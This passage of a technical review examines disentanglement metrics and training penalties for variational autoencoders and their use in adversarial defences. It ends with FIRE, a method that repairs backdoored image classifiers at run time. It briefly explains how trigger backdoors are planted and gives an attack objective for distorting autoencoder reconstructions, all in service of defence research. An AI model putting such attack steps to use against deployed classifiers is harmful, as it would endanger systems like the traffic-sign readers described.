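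Splitting a factor across codes isn't always a fault in the model. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* that a model might naturally describe an angle by its cosine and sine. A shape rotated by 359 degrees looks almost the same as one rotated by 0, and a single code on a straight line can't follow that circle without a jump. Two codes avoid the jump, but they contain about the same amount of information about the angle, so the angle's MIG is close to 0. An editor who knows about the pair can still rotate the shape cleanly by changing both codes.

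### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

Eastwood and Williams proposed a set of three scores in 2018, known as DCI. The researcher trains one predictor per factor, which receives all the codes at once, and records how important each code is to each prediction. The importances form a table R(i, j), with a row for each code and a column for each factor. Dividing each row by its sum gives the shares P(i, j), and then

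disentanglement of code i = 1 + sum over factors j of P(i, j) × log_K P(i, j)

where K is the number of factors. The sum is the negative of the row's entropy. A code that matters for one factor only gets 1, and a code that matters equally for all of them gets 0. The overall score is a weighted average in which important codes count for more.

Suppose there are two factors and a code has importance 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. The code's disentanglement is 1 + 0.9 × log2(0.9) + 0.1 × log2(0.1) = 1 − 0.14 − 0.33, or about 0.53. If the dataset had five factors and the code had no importance for the other three, the logarithm would have base 5 and the code would score 0.80. DCI values from datasets with different numbers of factors, such as dSprites and 3D Shapes, therefore cannot be compared directly.

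Completeness applies the same formula to the columns, with the number of codes as the base of the logarithm. If two codes carry the same factor equally and carry no other factor, both have a disentanglement of 1, but the factor has a MIG of 0. The factor's completeness is 0.37 in a model with three codes and rises to 0.70 in a model with ten, even if the extra codes carry no information.

Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictors. It shows whether the encoder has discarded a factor. If it has, editing the codes cannot control that factor.

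All three scores depend on the choice of predictor. A lasso regression favours solutions that use few codes, so if two codes are identical, it may give one of them all the importance. That would hide a split that an ensemble of decision trees would show.

| Score | Detects a code that mixes factors? | Detects a factor split over codes? |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE score | Only if the mixing is nearly even | No |
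| FactorVAE score | Only if the mixing is nearly even | No |
| MIG | Only if the mixing also spreads a factor over several codes | Yes |
| SAP | Only if the mixing also spreads a factor over several codes | Yes |
| DCI disentanglement | Yes | No |
| DCI completeness | Only if the mixing also spreads a factor over several codes | Yes |

Separate scores for purity and splitting are more useful for planning an edit than one total. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) uses DCI, because predictor-based scores generally perform best, and a newer set of scores called InfoMEC. InfoMEC also reports purity (as modularity) and lack of splitting (as compactness) separately.

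### One set of models, several rankings

In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of autoencoder on 3D Shapes and computed all five scores. Four of the six either add a training penalty meant to separate factors or change the weight of an existing penalty. The standard VAE does neither, and VQ-VAE replaces continuous codes with entries from a fixed codebook. The scores are averages over three training runs.

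| Model | DCI disentanglement | FactorVAE score | MIG | SAP | Beta-VAE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.867 | 0.996 | 0.089 | 0.231 | 0.227 |
| Beta-VAE | 0.805 | 0.871 | 0.169 | 0.224 | 0.230 |
| FactorVAE | 0.749 | 0.802 | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.238 |
| Beta-TC-VAE | 0.681 | 0.778 | 0.049 | 0.083 | 0.227 |
| Standard VAE | 0.669 | 0.766 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.232 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.424 | 0.226 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.225 |

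DIP-VAE-II leads on DCI and on the FactorVAE score, while beta-VAE has almost twice its MIG. SAP is better read as a tie. Roy and colleagues name beta-VAE as the leader, but DIP-VAE-II is slightly ahead in their table, and the spread between runs is ten times the difference. The DCI lead is also uncertain because it rests on two runs of DIP-VAE-II. The calculation failed on the third because some codes carried no information.

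DIP-VAE-II may split single factors across several codes, which would explain most of the disagreement between the metrics. These models have ten codes for six factors, so several codes can carry the same factor. Each code could then carry mostly one factor, as DCI and the FactorVAE score suggest, while the second-best code for a factor is nearly as good as the best, as the low MIG suggests. Roy and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the model's codes predict single factors strongly but don't match them one-to-one.

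Which model is better therefore depends on the edit. A detector like FM-Defense needs codes free of class information, so purity matters more and DIP-VAE-II looks better. A defence that removes a factor by suppressing a single code needs the factor to be concentrated in that code. Beta-VAE comes closer to this, but its MIG of 0.169 means that the best code's lead over the next averages only 17 per cent of a factor's information. Suppressing one code would probably leave much of the factor behind in either model.

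The beta-VAE scores in the table barely differ between models and are only slightly above 0.167, the accuracy of guessing randomly among six factors. Roy and colleagues conclude that the score discriminates poorly, but a problem in how they computed it is at least as likely. For DIP-VAE-II, the least variable code identifies the fixed factor in 99.6 per cent of batches, so a linear classifier working from similar differences should also do well.

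The scores sometimes move together. In *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026) changed how a diffusion-based autoencoder weights its training loss. All three of their scores rose on the same dataset: DCI from 0.83 to 0.93, the FactorVAE score from 0.92 to 0.97 and MIG from 0.22 to 0.40. A score means little unless the metric is named, since the improved model looks nearly perfect on DCI and FactorVAE but mediocre on MIG.

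### When two factors go together

Every combination of factors appears equally often in these datasets, which is rarely true outside them. Tall people tend to have long feet, and in celebrity photographs beards go with other attributes. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, introduced such correlations deliberately. In one version of 3D Shapes, for example, the object's size and its orientation tended to rise together. They drew the training images with probability

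p(c1, c2) ∝ exp( −(c1 − α × c2)² / (2σ²) )

where c1 and c2 are the two factors, α matches their ranges, and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. This part of the study covered 2,880 models with six different penalties.

When object size and orientation were strongly correlated, the models typically used two codes for the pair, but each code mixed both factors. One code followed the main trend, from small objects at low angles to large objects at high angles, and the other followed departures from that trend. Träuble and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of factors shared codes. For size and orientation, the measure rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.38 with the strongest correlation, while the median for other pairs stayed near 0.09. They also proved, under certain assumptions, that a model with independent codes can match correlated data perfectly only if it is entangled,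 because a disentangled model would generate combinations of factors that are missing from the data.

None of the five standard scores showed a clear trend as the correlation between the two factors grew, whether the team computed them on correlated or uncorrelated images. When the team recalculated the scores for those two factors alone, DCI tracked the entanglement, while the others showed a weak trend or none.

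Träuble and colleagues partly blame averaging, which can have a large effect. With six factors and six equally important codes, four of them pure and two mixing the same pair of factors evenly, the pure codes get a DCI disentanglement score of 1 and the mixed ones 0.61, for an average of 0.87. Computed on the mixed pair of factors alone, the score is 0. A model with a global score as high as that of DIP-VAE-II on 3D Shapes could therefore have two factors that no single-code edit can separate. A defender should compute the score for the factor to be edited and those that must not change, because the average over all factors can hide entanglement between them.

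### Scoring directions instead of axes

A model with mixed codes can still contain the information needed to separate the factors. With labels for only 100 images, Träuble and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the two entangled codes and reduced their measure of entanglement between size and orientation from 0.38 to 0.17. All five standard scores treat each code as a separate unit, so they penalise a model that represents each factor along a separate direction if those directions combine several codes.

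Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025), in *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions*, propose finding the directions first and scoring those. Their method fixes one factor at some value, encodes many images in which the others vary, and uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which the codes vary least. Repeating this for other values gives a set of unit vectors u1, u2 and so on. The direction for the factor is the unit vector u that best agrees with all of them:

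maximise the sum over n of (u · u_n)²

They then project the codes onto the directions for all the factors and compute MIG on the projections, calling this score PCA MIG. A similarly modified FactorVAE score predicts the fixed factor by comparing directions instead of counting votes.

The effect was largest for the AVAE, an autoencoder whose training makes the codes of all images together follow a bell curve but doesn't align factors with axes. On 3D Shapes, its MIG rose from 0.08 to 0.67 and its FactorVAE score from 73 to 92 per cent, averaged over ten runs. Beta-TC-VAE had the highest ordinary MIG, but it rose only from 0.40 to 0.46, so a designer relying on the ordinary scores would have rejected the model whose directions best separated the factors.

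Not every model's scores improved. On dSprites, beta-TC-VAE's FactorVAE score fell from 76 to 69 per cent and its MIG from 0.20 to 0.18, though the new scores varied between runs by more than these drops. One possible cause is a code that carries no information, which would vary least whichever factor the researcher fixed.

A high PCA MIG still doesn't guarantee a clean edit. In the opening section's example, where code 1 = s1 and code 2 = 0.5 × s1 + s2, only code 2 varies when s1 is fixed, so the method picks the axis of code 1 as the direction for s1. Projecting onto that axis recovers s1 perfectly, but an edit along it also changes s2. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, the method finds a filter, not a pattern. The two coincide when there are as many directions as codes and the directions are all perpendicular. Saha and colleagues give better evidence for editing than the score itself. They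 report that the AVAE's six directions were almost perpendicular and that moving along each one changed one factor in the decoded pictures, with almost no overlap apart from a slight link between object colour and shape.

### Measuring what an edit does

The scores so far test how codes respond to images. A score from Suter and colleagues adds the idea of an intervention, but on the factors. It asks how far a code can move when the factor it is supposed to represent stays fixed and the others change. For each value of that factor, the researcher finds the change in the other factors that shifts the code's average value most, and then averages these largest shifts over all values:

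interventional robustness = 1 − (average largest shift with the code's own factor fixed) / (largest shift with no factor fixed)

A value of 1 means the other factors cannot move the code at all. Measuring the worst case suits a security setting, because an attacker can look for the one combination that causes trouble. In one model, Suter and colleagues found a code that followed the size of the dSprites shape almost linearly. It ranked in the top 18 per cent by a DCI-type score but in the bottom 4 per cent by robustness, because changes in position or rotation could still shift it considerably. The two scores also ranked whole models differently. Beta-TC-VAE came first of five on robustness, at 0.72, and last on the DCI-type score, at 0.16. Suter and colleagues attribute the low DCI-type score partly to the model using few codes and partly to its designers not counting shape as a factor.

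Interventional robustness still concerns the encoder alone. To measure an edit, one has to change a code and examine the decoder's output. When the factors are known, a researcher can do this in four steps:

1. Train a separate classifier for each factor on the original images, and check its accuracy on images held back from training.
2. Encode an image, decode it without any edit, and record what every classifier reports. This baseline keeps errors of reconstruction from counting as effects of the edit.
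3. Change one code by a fixed amount within its normal range, decode again, and record the new reports.
4. Repeat for many images and all codes.

The results fill a table of effects:

effect(i, j) = average change in factor j after editing code i / range of factor j

The average uses absolute changes, so that opposite changes in different images don't cancel. For shape and other categories, the effect is the share of images whose predicted category changes. In each row, the entry for the intended factor is the target effect and the rest is collateral change:

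collateral share of code i = sum of the unintended effects in row i / sum of all effects in row i

The columns reveal splitting. If no single code can move a factor through its whole range, an edit has to involve several.

The small examples in the next table show how far the other scores can differ from this measurement. They assume two independent factors spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a decoder that exactly reverses the encoder. In the last column, two codes hold copies of s1, a third holds s2, and the decoder averages the copies. The DCI values use linear regression weights as importances.

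| Measure | Factors rotated by 30 degrees | Code 1 = s1, code 2 = 0.5 × s1 + s2 | s1 copied into two codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SAP | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Interventional robustness | 0.63 for both codes | 1 for code 1, 0.67 for code 2 | 1 for every code |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.05 for both codes | 0.08 for code 1, 1 for code 2 | 1 for every code |
| Collateral share of an edit | 0.37 for both codes | 0.33 for code 1, 0 for code 2 | 0 for every code |

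Interventional robustness ranks the codes in the middle column in the wrong order for editing, because it tests only what changes a code. DCI ranks them correctly because its predictor combines all the codes and so has to reverse the encoder's mixing, as the decoder does. In this linear example, the regression weights equal the effects of the edits, but this isn't guaranteed with decision trees or a nonlinear decoder. In the last column, editing one copy of s1 changes no other factor but produces only half the intended effect, and SAP is the only score in the table that falls.

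*Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images* (2024) comes closest to the four-step check. It changes one unit of the representation, classifies the decoded image, and compares the result with the classification of the unedited reconstruction. Its DMM score is the entropy of the factors' shares of the total change, which is lowest when only one factor changes. Its DCM score counts how many factors changed. Entropy depends on how the changes are distributed and not on their size, so an edit with almost no effect can still get a good DMM score, and a defender would have to report the target effect as well.

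Roy and colleagues also decode edited codes, but they measure the change in pixels, using the average squared difference between the images before and after the edit. They call this causal effect strength. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, it fell as DCI rose (r = −0.95 and −0.98, over five kinds of model). The smaller changes could mean that the edits affected other factors less or that they affected the target factor less, and we cannot tell which from the pixels. Changing the floor's colour also alters far more pixels than changing the object's shape, even if each edit changes exactly one factor.

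The four-step check also has weaknesses. An edit can make the decoder produce images unlike those the classifiers were trained on, which makes their predictions unreliable. A classifier trained on data where size and orientation are correlated may predict a change in size when only the orientation has changed. The check also covers only labelled factors, and the standard labels for the digits that FM-Defense protects give only the class. FM-Defense's resistance vector, computed on clean images, is already a version of the check for class, but it cannot show whether the thickness code also alters the slant.

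## Training autoencoders to separate factors

Beta-VAE, FactorVAE, beta-TC-VAE and DIP-VAE, which the scores ranked so differently on 3D Shapes, are ordinary VAEs trained without labels, using a loss modified to penalise dependence between codes. This is done in the hope that codes which vary independently will each follow one factor. FM-Defense adds a total correlation penalty to its digit encoder for the same reason.

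### Penalties on dependence between codes

Beta-VAE multiplies the KL term of the ordinary VAE loss by a weight β greater than 1:

loss = reconstruction error + β × KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The average of the KL term over all training images is the sum of three quantities:

average KL = I(image; codes) + total correlation + sum over codes j of KL( q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j) )

I(image; codes) is the information the codes carry about the image, and the final sum measures how far the distribution of each code's values over the whole dataset departs from a bell curve. A larger β penalises every term more heavily, including the information the decoder needs to redraw the image.

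The definition of total correlation is

total correlation = KL( q(z) ‖ q(z_1) × q(z_2) × … × q(z_d) )

where q(z) is the distribution of code vectors over the whole dataset and the product is the distribution that the same codes would have if they were independent. Two codes that jointly follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.8 have a total correlation of −½ log2(1 − 0.8²), or about 0.74 bits. Independent codes have a total correlation of 0.

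FactorVAE and beta-TC-VAE put extra weight on this quantity alone:

loss = VAE loss + γ × total correlation

Neither method can compute the total correlation exactly during training, because q(z) depends on every image in the dataset. FactorVAE trains a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish real code vectors from shuffled ones. A shuffled vector takes each code's value from a different image, which breaks any dependence between the codes. If D(z) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to a vector being real, the average of log( D(z) / (1 − D(z)) ) over real vectors approximates the total correlation. When the discriminator cannot distinguish real vectors from shuffled ones, D(z) is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.

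Beta-TC-VAE estimates q(z) from the current batch of images by adding up how likely each image was to produce a given code vector. The estimate is biased and needs large batches. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* notes that the model behaves much like beta-VAE when batches are small.

DIP-VAE works with covariances, which are easier to compute:

penalty = λ1 × sum over pairs i ≠ j of Cov(i, j)² + λ2 × sum over codes i of ( Cov(i, i) − 1 )²

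DIP-VAE adds a penalty that pushes the covariance between different codes towards 0 and the variance of each code towards 1. DIP-VAE-I applies the penalty to the encoder's means, and DIP-VAE-II applies it to the random values drawn around them. But covariance captures only linear dependence. For example, if code 1 is symmetric around zero and code 2 is the square of code 1, their covariance is 0 even though code 1 completely determines code 2.

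### The cost in reconstruction

All these penalties trade off against reconstruction accuracy, and beta-VAE loses the most accuracy because it directly penalises information about the image. In *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, image quality fell as the penalty weight rose for both beta-VAE and beta-TC-VAE, but more slowly for beta-TC-VAE. A strong total correlation penalty still removed fine facial features from reconstructed celebrity portraits.

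Losing detail matters more in a purifier than in face editing, where an artist may accept a slightly smooth result. A purifier's reconstruction goes to a classifier, so it has to keep whatever determines the label. That can be a small detail, such as the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8, and losing it adds little to an error measured over all pixels. Clean images are damaged too, because FM-Defense's threshold is so high that most clean digits go through the purifier.

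### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Independent codes need not match the factors a person would name. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can be sure of finding disentangled codes from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data. Their proof takes any set of independent factors and constructs new variables that have the same joint distribution, although each one depends on every factor:

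1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile, a number between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into the matching value of a standard bell curve.
3. Rotate the resulting vector so that every coordinate mixes with every other.
4. Convert the rotated values back to percentiles, and then to the factors' original scales.

Only the rotation mixes the factors. It leaves the bell curve unchanged, so the rotated values are also independent, and the last step restores the original distribution.

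Suppose that stroke thickness and slant each range evenly from 0 to 1, and that a digit has thickness 0.8 and slant 0.5. The corresponding bell-curve values are 0.84 and 0. The 45-degree rotation from the opening section turns them into 0.60 and −0.60, and converting these to percentiles gives the new variables, 0.72 and 0.28. If the thickness rises to 0.9 and the slant stays the same, the new variables become 0.82 and 0.18, so both change.

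A drawing program could sample thickness and slant directly, or it could sample two mixtures of them and undo the mixing before drawing. Both would produce the same collection of images, so a training method that uses only the images has to return the same codes in both cases. Those codes can match thickness and slant or the mixtures, but not both.

The theorem concerns arbitrary data, but real images may have structure that suits a particular network or penalty, so a method can still succeed in practice. The mixing also destroys no information, so a defender with a few labels can partly undo it, as Träuble and colleagues did.

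### What determined the scores in 12,600 models

Locatello and colleagues then tested whether the penalties work in practice. They compared six methods: beta-VAE, FactorVAE, beta-TC-VAE, both versions of DIP-VAE, and AnnealedVAE, which gradually relaxes a limit on how much information the codes may carry. They trained each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds, on seven datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had the same network design and ten codes. The datasets included 3D Shapes, dSprites and altered versions of dSprites, one with pieces of Munch's *The Scream* as backgrounds.

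As the penalty on dependence between codes grew, the total correlation of the sampled codes generally fell, but that of the encoder's means, which researchers usually score and edit, generally rose. DIP-VAE-I, which penalises covariance between the means directly, was the exception. Noise can produce this pattern. Suppose the means of two codes each have a variance of 0.2 and a covariance of 0.15, and the encoder adds independent noise with a variance of 0.8. The means then have a correlation of 0.75, but the sampled codes have a correlation of only 0.15. Training can therefore lower the penalty by making the codes noisier, without separating the factors.

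Five of the six disentanglement scores ranked the models in broadly similar ways. Agreement was strong on dSprites and two of its variants and mild on the other datasets. The rankings from MIG and DCI were especially close, as were those from the beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores. The exception was modularity, which measures whether each code shares information with only one factor. Scores that give similar rankings across thousands of models, many of them poor, can still differ on which model is best, as MIG and DCI do in Roy and colleagues' results on 3D Shapes. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) expanded the experiment to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets. It traced systematic differences between scores both to how each score defines disentanglement and to how it estimates the link between codes and factors.

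On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in a score. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41 per cent. Locatello and colleagues conclude that settings and seeds matter more than the method, which is true of the two combined. The method alone still explained nearly as much as the seed, so the choice is not trivial. However, no method was consistently best, and a lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. Retraining FM-Defense's digit encoder with a new seed might therefore produce noticeably different codes and a different detector.

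A defender could train many encoders and keep the best, but would need a way to identify it. Locatello and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the disentanglement scores and reconstruction error, the KL term or estimated total correlation, none of which needs labels. They also tried choosing the method and penalty strength on a labelled dataset and reusing them elsewhere. They counted how often the chosen settings did at least as well as a model picked at random, which would happen about half the time by chance.

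| Score used for the comparison | Same dataset, new seed (%) | Different dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7 | 59.3 |
| Different score | 62.6 | 54.9 |

Settings tuned on synthetic shapes would therefore be only slightly better than a guess on photographs, where a defender needs them.

To check whether disentangled codes make later tasks easier, the team also trained classifiers to recover the factors from the codes. Accuracy rose with most disentanglement scores on the dSprites datasets and to some extent on 3D Shapes, but not on the other datasets. The scores also tend to be higher for codes that carry more information, which may explain part of the link. To test whether disentanglement reduces the number of labels needed, the team divided each classifier's accuracy after 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have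 higher ratios. Few of the models had well-disentangled codes, so these results are only weak evidence about such codes, and they are not direct evidence about editing.

### Learning from pairs of images

Related images can supply the missing assumption. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) describes weakly supervised methods that train on pairs of related images, such as two views of the same scene. These methods don't need labels for the factors. They only need the images to be related in a certain way, for example by sharing most of their factors, as neighbouring video frames do. Under suitable assumptions, such methods can provably recover the true factors.

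The two-factor example shows why training on pairs helps. If two images differ only in s1, by 1, and each code follows one factor, then code 1 differs by 1 and code 2 is the same in both images. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the codes differ by 0.71 and −0.71. Both sets of codes fit single images equally well, but only the aligned codes describe the pair with a single change. A loss that favours few changes can therefore distinguish the two sets. Ada-GVAE, a method that trains on pairs, treats the codes that differ least within a pair as shared and replaces each with its average over the two images.

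The factors have to change separately in the pairs. If thickness and slant always changed together, the autoencoder could use a single code for both and describe every pair with one change. The guarantees also assume unlimited data and hold only for images like those used in training, as Schott and colleagues point out.

A simpler kind of pair may be enough for an attack detector. Two drawings of a 7, for example, share a class but differ in thickness, slant and width. A defender with class labels can form thousands of such pairs and train some codes to stay the same within each pair and the others to carry the differences. This would leave thickness mixed with slant, but FM-Defense's detector can tolerate that.

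### When a stronger penalty empties the codes

A defender can't rely on raising β to separate the codes, because MIG and SAP usually peak at a moderate β and then fall. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (Vu, Wan and Wei, 2026) attributes the fall to a loss of information. The β penalty reduces how much information the codes carry about the image, and beyond some point they become mostly noise.

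They proved this for a simplified autoencoder in which every step is linear and all noise follows a bell curve. Its encoder computes

codes = B × data + noise

where the matrix B sets how strongly the codes respond to the data. From the equations that hold at a minimum of the loss, the team derived an update rule that shrinks B by a factor of about β^n over n rounds. With β = 4, ten rounds divide it by roughly a million. For any β above 1, B tends to zero and the codes carry no information about the factors.

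A code that responds to only one factor can still have low MIG and SAP scores if most of its variance is noise. If a code equals b × s1 plus noise with a variance of 1, where s1 also has a variance of 1 and no other code carries it, the share of variance that the code and s1 have in common is b² / (b² + 1). This share is also s1's contribution to SAP. It is 0.90 when b = 3, 0.50 when b = 1 and 0.01 when b = 0.1, although the code is equally pure in all three cases. MIG falls for the same reason. A defender who sees a low MIG or SAP should therefore also check DCI's informativeness to find out whether the codes are mixed, split or empty.

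Editing an empty code does not change the reconstruction, because the decoder has learned not to use it. In FM-Defense, varying such a code would add no evidence beyond the label of the unedited reconstruction. If every code were empty, the purifier would return the same average picture for every input.

When Vu and colleagues trained deep image autoencoders on dSprites, 3D Shapes and photographs of a robotic arm (MPI3D-real), with β ranging from 1 to 256, the codes lost information gradually as β rose, with no sharp threshold at β = 1. The loss was steepest on the photographs, the most realistic of the three datasets. In the linear model, the codes stop carrying information as soon as β exceeds 1, probably because the decoder can learn noise of any shape and so can match the overall distribution of the data without using the codes.

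### Two recent alternatives

Vu and colleagues counter the loss of information with the λβ-VAE, which adds a second reconstruction term to the beta-VAE loss:

loss = beta-VAE loss + λ × squared difference between input and reconstruction

They trained ordinary beta-VAEs for 150,000 steps, then continued for another 50,000 with λ set between 0 and 32. At high β, a positive λ improved reconstructions and kept MIG and SAP from collapsing. This would suit a defence that has to return a usable image. But rewarding reconstruction more has much the same effect as penalising information less, so a lower β might have given part of the same benefit. The team also acknowledges that informative codes can still mix factors, because the new term does not overcome the impossibility theorem.

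In *Disentanglement in Difference*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) drop independence as the training target, arguing that lower total correlation does not consistently raise disentanglement. They train an image generator whose input is a vector of codes. They generate one image from a vector, a second after slightly changing one code in that vector, and a third after slightly changing a different code instead. A difference encoder converts the changes from the first image to each of the other two into difference vectors. Training pushes these two vectors apart, so that different codes produce visibly different kinds of change.

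Zhang and colleagues report that their method beats established ones on dSprites and 3D Shapes. Because it uses no labels, it must depend on the assumption that the changes the difference encoder separates most easily are the ones a person would name. It also has a practical drawback for a defence, because a separate encoder learns to recover codes only from generated images, and no part of the loss requires the system to reproduce a real input accurately.

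### Disentanglement and unfamiliar images

Schott and colleagues tested whether models can recognise factors in unfamiliar combinations or at unfamiliar values. For example, a model might train on small hearts and large squares, then have to predict the size of large hearts. They compared 17 approaches and more than 2,000 models, including beta-VAE, three methods that learn from pairs, and ordinary networks trained with full labels. For the autoencoders and pair-based methods, they froze the encoder and trained a small network to predict the factors from its codes.

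Across these models, DCI disentanglement correlated with prediction accuracy at 0.63, though the strength of the correlation varied with the dataset and the type of test. The models still generally predicted unfamiliar images less accurately than the fully supervised networks did. The team computed DCI on test images as well as training images, so an encoder that failed on unfamiliar images could score badly on both DCI and accuracy. This may account for some of the correlation.

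They also gave the prediction network perfectly disentangled codes for the test images, and it predicted almost without error (R² of at least 0.99). The problem therefore lies in the encoder, but the experiment doesn't show how to train a better one. When a factor lay outside the training range, models of all kinds tended to predict a value closer to the training average. A purifier with the same weakness could redraw an unusually thick digit with an ordinary stroke, even if nobody had attacked the image.

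### Disentanglement and deliberate attacks

An attacker can also target the autoencoder itself. In *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, the attacker adds a faint distortion d to an image x so that the VAE reconstructs a different image of the attacker's choice, for example turning one celebrity into another. The distortion minimises

attack loss = KL( q(z|x + d) ‖ q(z|target) ) + λ × size of d

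A high final loss means the attacker failed to bring the codes close to the target's. On dSprites, chairs and faces, the loss rose as the total correlation penalty increased, although very strong penalties often reduced it again.

A VAE is vulnerable if a small change to the image moves its codes a long way, or if a small change to the codes drastically alters the decoded image. According to the researchers, the penalty made the encoder spread each image's codes more widely, so neighbouring images overlapped in latent space and the decoder had to produce similar images for similar codes. They state that better disentanglement was generally not the cause of the resistance to attack, and their plot of MIG against resistance is consistent with this.

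They then built the Seatbelt-VAE, which has several layers of codes. Its decoder uses all the layers, so an attacker cannot succeed by changing only the lowest one. Training penalises total correlation in the top layer. The next table gives the accuracy, on house-number photographs (SVHN) and CIFAR-10, of classifiers that worked from each model's reconstructions or codes. The team tried two classifiers on the reconstructions, and the table shows results for the convolutional network, a standard design for images. The clean figures are the accuracy under attack plus the reported drop.

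| Classifier input | VAE, clean / attacked (%) | Beta-TC-VAE, clean / attacked (%) | Seatbelt-VAE, clean / attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN reconstructions | 67 / 13 | 64 / 36 | 67 / 41 |
| SVHN codes | 72 / 15 | 69 / 46 | 78 / 57 |
| CIFAR-10 reconstructions | 44 / 7 | 42 / 32 | 41 / 34 |
| CIFAR-10 codes | 57 / 16 | 49 / 26 | 48 / 39 |

The penalty helped considerably under attack, but none of these models would make a good purifier for CIFAR-10. Even without an attack, neither classifier exceeded 49 per cent accuracy on their reconstructions, whereas Yang and colleagues' ordinary classifier reached 96 per cent on the original images. The attack discouraged large distortions but did not cap their size, so the models may have faced distortions of different sizes.

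The rotation in the impossibility theorem explains why disentanglement cannot account for this protection. Rotating a trained VAE's codes after the encoder and undoing the rotation before the decoder leaves every reconstruction unchanged. The KL divergence between two code distributions also stays the same, so the attacker faces the same loss. Only the disentanglement changes, because each code now mixes several factors. Every disentangled autoencoder therefore has an entangled counterpart with identical resistance to this attack. The same reasoning weakens the link that Schott and colleagues found, since their prediction network could undo a rotation in its first layer and predict just as well from the mixed codes.

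A rotation does change the effect of editing a single code. This suggests a direct test of FM-Defense that is missing from its published results. A researcher could run the detector on a trained encoder, rotate the codes, set new thresholds on clean images, and run it again with edits of comparable size. The reconstructions and their resistance to attack would be identical in both runs. If detection got worse after the rotation, the aligned codes were helping it. If detection stayed the same, separating the factors did not help, though the total correlation penalty may still have helped by making the latent space smoother.

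## Undoing a backdoor along a direction, without disentangled codes: FIRE

The rotation test would compare aligned codes with mixed ones in the same autoencoder. Some backdoor defences go further and edit the latent space of ordinary classifiers, which are trained with no penalty for mixing factors. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. In a common version, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small sticker, to some training images and gives them all the same target label. The trained classifier labels normal images correctly but assigns almost any image with the trigger to the target class.

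*Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) describes feature-space inference-time repair (FIRE), which corrects images containing a backdoor trigger while the classifier is running. The motivating case is a self-driving car whose camera sees a road sign with a trigger sticker. The car cannot ignore the sign, so it needs the right label at once. The defender has a small set of clean images (100 in the experiments) and can read and change the classifier's activations, but cannot retrain it. A separate detector flags suspicious images, and FIRE corrects only those.

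### Estimating the direction

FIRE assumes that, at some layer, the trigger shifts the activations of every image by roughly the same vector. If the defender knows the trigger, estimating that vector is easy. The defender adds the trigger to clean images and averages the differences:

b = average over images of [ h(image with trigger) − h(clean image) ]

where h(image) is the vector of activations at the chosen layer. Whatever the picture shows cancels within each pair.

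More often the defender has only flagged images and some unrelated clean ones. FIRE then combines two rougher estimates. One compares the average flagged image with the average clean image. The other compares the flagged images with altered copies of themselves, after a blur and a change of colours, because earlier work found that such changes damage triggers more than they damage the objects in the picture. In the experiments both estimates have equal weight:

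b = 0.5 × (mean of flagged − mean of clean) + 0.5 × (mean of flagged − mean of altered flagged)

The repair subtracts this vector, and the remaining layers compute the label from the result:

corrected activations = activations − α × b

Ahlers and colleagues set α to 1. Since b keeps its full length, the edit moves the activations back by the estimated average distance that the trigger moved them.

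### The best layer depends on the attack

FIRE tests seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. It uses an 18-layer network on both datasets and also a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10, which gives 21 backdoored models. Before any defence, 20 of the models classified about 90 per cent or more of triggered images as the target class. The exception was the model for the Blind attack on GTSRB, where training went wrong and clean accuracy was only 57 per cent.

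To find out where the edit works, FIRE first estimated b from 100 pairs with a known trigger and corrected one layer at a time. The next table shows the results for the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The last five columns give the percentage of triggered images that regained their true label.

| Attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success before repair (%) | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
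|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a patch) | 91.8 | 94.5 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 91.3 | 78.6 |
| Blended (a faint overlay) | 93.6 | 99.8 | 93.0 | 90.2 | 78.8 | 67.6 | 50.6 |
| Blind | 80.2 | 99.6 | 74.3 | 76.0 | 76.5 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| Bpp | 91.0 | 99.6 | 0.7 | 82.7 | 85.7 | 84.3 | 66.6 |
| FTrojan | 93.6 | 100.0 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 75.6 | 55.1 | 38.9 |
| InputAware (varies by image) | 91.3 | 97.4 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 22.4 | 88.1 |
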